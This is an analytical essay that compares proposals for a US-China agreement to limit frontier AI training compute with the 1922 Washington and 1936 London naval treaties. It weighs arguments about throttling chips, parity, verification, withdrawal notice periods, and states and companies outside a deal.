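In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. The obvious way to do that is to tighten controls on chips and on remote access to them. According to Mahmood, some American policymakers want to go further and extend the US lead to as much as two years before negotiating, so that China would settle for fear of worse terms later.

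The naval record supports the premise about permanence. Japan accepted 60 per cent in a treaty that could end after 1936, and gave notice at the first opportunity. The evidence that the threat worked is less clear. American building capacity put pressure on Japan in 1921, and Harding was prepared to race if the others refused. But Hughes also offered to stop building immediately, and Katō Tomosaburō won a freeze on bases and kept the *Mutsu*.

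Pressuring Japan without an acceptable offer later worked badly. Japan did not return to the limits when the United States built up its fleet, and by 1941 the prospect of falling behind had given its leaders a reason to attack. A two-year American lead in AI might persuade China to settle, or it might lead China to take greater risks while it still could. The case for throttling would be stronger with evidence that Chinese leaders expected a chip shortage to last and would trust an American promise to end the restrictions.

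### Do only equals sign?

Mahmood argues that every bilateral strategic arms agreement came either at overall parity or after one side decided to lock in a disadvantage because it could not win. His examples are US treaties with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, that set equal limits on nuclear warheads or missile defences. He adds that no two unequal states have ever agreed to regulate a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or constrained the other's development.

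The 1922 treaty involved five powers, so it falls outside the wording of his rule, but it is a good test of the idea. Japan fits his exception, because Katō Tomosaburō had said in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States, and he accepted a smaller fleet two years later. The treaty also made Japan abandon most of a battleship programme it had already begun, which seems to contradict the claim that no such deal has constrained the weaker side.

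Britain is a counterexample to the other half of the claim. It gave up a large lead and accepted equality, though mainly because it expected to lose its lead in modern ships anyway. The United States also gave up a possible lead. If all three navies had finished the ships on Hughes's list, the American fleet would have been 44 per cent larger than the British one, though Congress might not have paid to finish the American ships.

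The Anglo-German agreement of 1935 was both bilateral and unequal, but it lasted only while Germany could not build much more than it allowed.

Inequality therefore doesn't rule out a deal. Each of the three main naval powers had reason to think it might do worse without one, and that matters more than whether they were equal. Japan could see how many ships its budget would buy. It is less clear whether China would do worse without a deal. It makes few advanced chips, but algorithms have been improving by a factor of three to six a year. At that rate, a developer can match a model seven months later with roughly a third to a half of the original computing power. A country short of chips can reasonably hope to stay close behind, whereas Japan had no comparable way to make up for a shortage of money and steel.

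### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, wants the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* recommends a crisis channel, voluntary norms and discussion of military AI. It cites two earlier treaty failures. Japan openly left the naval treaties and built what it liked, while the other signatories had organised their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. The institute thinks an AI agreement would be prone to both failures, because nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules.

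The naval half of this argument is weak. The institute says Japan withdrew in 1934 and then began unrestricted construction, but Japan only gave notice that year and remained bound by the treaty for two more. After that, Britain began five battleships before Japan began one, and Japan never overcame the American advantage in building capacity.

The biological example is a better warning. A data centre with 100,000 chips is harder to hide than a laboratory, but outsiders cannot see what the chips are doing. The institute goes too far when it says that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, since training compute is a rough equivalent. Its warning that finance ministries might negotiate technical limits they do not understand is more convincing. It notes that Bessent was to lead the American side, and that Beijing sent diplomats without technical expertise to an earlier round of talks under President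 Biden.

The institute's preferred measures are close to what the two governments have done so far. They require little sacrifice and could help in an emergency, but they would not slow anyone down.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested a less sweeping test in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). The paper predates the present debate and concerns military uses of AI. From past successes and failures, they concluded that arms control has to be both desirable and feasible. Governments judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Feasibility depends on such things as whether the limit is clear, whether others can check compliance and how many states have to take part.

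Battleships were valuable and nobody thought them especially horrible, but the Washington Treaty's limits were clear, the ships were easy to count and only five governments had to agree. A compute cap could be as clear and might need fewer governments at first, but compliance would be harder to check. The larger difference is that the United States and China both expect great economic and military gains from AI and have yet to decide that the dangers outweigh them.

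### How a member could leave

Before governments join a deal, they will look closely at how they could leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap safely. A member could withdraw before the period ended in extraordinary circumstances. He assumes that no signatory could switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be damage to a country's reputation.

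Finke also notes that a plain expiry date would let developers spend a cap's last years preparing to exceed it. Japan did this with cruisers designed to take bigger guns once the naval limits lapsed.

He recommends four months' notice for early withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is twelve months. With four months' notice, members could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had shorter notice periods.

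Finke's four-month notice period is not unusually short relative to construction time. The 1922 treaty required two years' notice, about half the time a departing navy needed to build its first new battleship. Four months is a third of the time planned for a gigawatt data centre, and the fastest one took that long to build.

The comparison is less reassuring when a member already has its data centres. Japan still had to build the *Yamato* after the naval limits ended, but a country with 100,000 H100 chips could prepare a training run during its notice period and do 10^26 operations within two weeks of leaving a compute agreement. Its partners would want much more than four months' warning.

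Finke's notice period has to be short enough for members to react quickly to an outside threat, but long enough to protect them from one another's sudden exit. The London treaty of 1936 handled these needs separately. Its escalator clause let members respond to an outsider's oversized ship after three months, while the treaty itself ran until the end of 1942. An AI agreement could likewise combine a fast escalator clause for outside threats with a year or more of notice for leaving altogether.

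### States and companies outside the deal

More outsiders could exceed a low cap than a high one. At 2025 prices, the 1,000 H100 chips that could do 10^24 operations in 12 days would cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford. The 10,000 chips needed to reach 10^26 in four months would cost about $310 million, not counting buildings and power. A low cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but more countries would have to join for it to work.

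The naval powers forbade their shipyards to build oversized warships for outsiders. A similar rule for AI would cover chip exports and remote access to data centres. It could hold back most countries for some time, because few companies make advanced chips, and Mahmood puts even Russia up to four years behind the two leaders. Models that anyone can download are harder to control. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. An outsider could start from such a model instead of training its own.

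Companies present a problem that the naval powers hardly faced, because private shipyards built battleships for governments and had no fleets of their own. Leicht warns that if one major AI developer refuses to slow down, the world still faces almost as much risk. Competition law may also prevent American companies from agreeing to slow down, so he thinks the government would have to remove the legal barriers and then bind any company that still refused. Trump has shown no interest in doing so, and the September accord applies only to the companies that signed it.
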